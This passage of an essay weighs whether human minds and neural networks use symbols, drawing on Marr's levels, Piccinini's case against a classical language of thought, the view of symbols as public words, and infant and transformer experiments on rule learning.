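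They still leave a role for symbols, based on vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the *computational* level) and the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the *algorithmic* level). A cyclist's path round a corner may fit an equation that the cyclist never works out. Similarly, a grammar or a system of logic may correctly describe the problem that people and networks face, while the steps they take only approximate its rules. The networks' training data supports this division, because people produced that data with symbolic systems such as languages, computer code and mathematics.

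The argument from shared abilities works only if the networks manage without symbols at the algorithmic level, which the experiments on Llama and GPT-OSS put in doubt. If GPT-OSS handles grammar by binding words to roles, its success is no reason to think that people can do without such binding. It may even suggest that people need it, since a system that began with no symbols ended up with something like them. Griffiths and colleagues, two of whom (McCoy and Webb) also worked on those experiments, allow for this possibility. They mainly claim that anyone who believes in symbols at the algorithmic level now needs either new kinds of evidence or a better understanding of how networks do what they do.

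The training data also makes it harder to draw conclusions about people. If human thought is symbolic, human writing probably reflects that structure, and a network trained to imitate the writing may learn the structure from it. A network that learned only from what a child sees and hears would be a better test. Researchers have trained some networks in roughly this way, but Griffiths and colleagues say that these don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. If such networks still lacked these abilities however much they improved in other ways, the old argument for symbols in the mind would become somewhat stronger again. Griffiths and colleagues also want researchers to compare people's mistakes and reaction times with those of networks, since two systems with the same score may fail on different problems.

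### What kind of language the brain could run

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Piccinini asks which kinds of symbols the brain could process, and distinguishes two versions of the language of thought hypothesis. Both hold that some mental representations are like language, with parts that work as subjects and predicates and combine into sentences. The classical version adds that these representations are digital and that the brain processes them much as an ordinary computer would. The nonclassical version holds that they are not digital and that the brain processes them by ordinary neural computation, which responds to their structure but also to many other features.

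Piccinini argues that what we know about neurons rules out the classical version. Its supporters often reply that neuroscience concerns only how the brain implements a program, not which program it runs. He answers that an algorithm needs an architecture that can run it, such as a processor with a memory, and that the hardware limits which architectures are possible. Evidence about neurons is therefore also evidence about algorithms. He doesn't rely on the popular argument that computers work in series and brains in parallel, because a computer's circuits also do many things at once.

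A defender of the classical version could point out that a computer's circuits also sort continuous voltages into 0s and 1s, so signals in the brain might be graded in single neurons and digital at some higher level. That is fair in principle, but someone would have to find neural circuits that sort signals this way and a memory that stores the results. If neuroscientists found such a memory and showed that people use it in reasoning, Piccinini's case against the classical version would fail. His nonclassical version would be in doubt if the brain's representations of sentences had no parts that play the roles of subjects and predicates.

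The transformer experiments make the nonclassical version more plausible, though they don't show what brains do. In GPT-OSS, "polite" can move from the object to the subject, as a word in a language can, even though the model represents it by a continuous vector mixed with other information. Although the model runs on digital chips, the structure that McCoy and colleagues edited is in the vectors rather than the bits.

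Piccinini thinks the evidence supports an inner language only for human thinking that supports and depends on natural language, such as the thinking people experience as silent speech. Some researchers have proposed inner languages for many species, including insects, but he thinks these are much harder to establish.

### Symbols as public words

If the best-supported inner language is close to silent speech, the real symbols may be the words people speak and write. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held in the 1930s that children learn a public language, internalise it and then think with it. Piccinini lists the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Andy Clark among those who have developed similar ideas. In the strongest version of this view, the mind is a non-symbolic system that has learned to use words, numerals and diagrams as tools.

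The view explains long multiplication well. Someone who writes down the 3 and carries the 6 doesn't need a digital memory in the head, because the paper serves as one. The view also fits how language models now solve hard problems. They write out intermediate steps as text and read them back, so the transcript contains the distinct, lasting tokens that Newell and Simon required.

A reply in the online magazine Noema to an essay by Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning raises a difficulty for this view. How a system learns to manipulate symbols is a separate question from how it works once it has learned. Even if children get all their symbols from other people, their minds may contain symbols by the time they have finished learning. For example, someone who has learned to play chess without a board no longer needs the pieces, but must still keep track of where they are.

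Wu's network learned from programs written in a public notation, but it followed chains of three steps without writing anything down. So a system trained on public symbols can develop its own pointers, at least on a small scale. A supporter of the public view might accept this but say that the pointers are only a skill in using the notation. To refute that, researchers would need to find atoms, pointers and reusable parts in a system that had never learned from anything people wrote or said, such as a robot trained only on data from its own camera and movements. The public view would gain support if models that reason well in text turned out to do little reasoning when they had to answer immediately.

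In 1999, the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds, who can't yet speak, could learn rules such as ABA and ABB from made-up syllables and recognise them in new syllables. Many researchers took this as a sign that people have symbols before they have words. Because the test syllables were new, the infants couldn't have succeeded just by remembering which syllables go where. But Li and Webb's networks learned the same two rules, some with a flip rate close to zero. Nobody can transplant activity from one infant's brain to another's, so for now the infants' success shows that they can learn the rules, but not whether they use symbols to do so.
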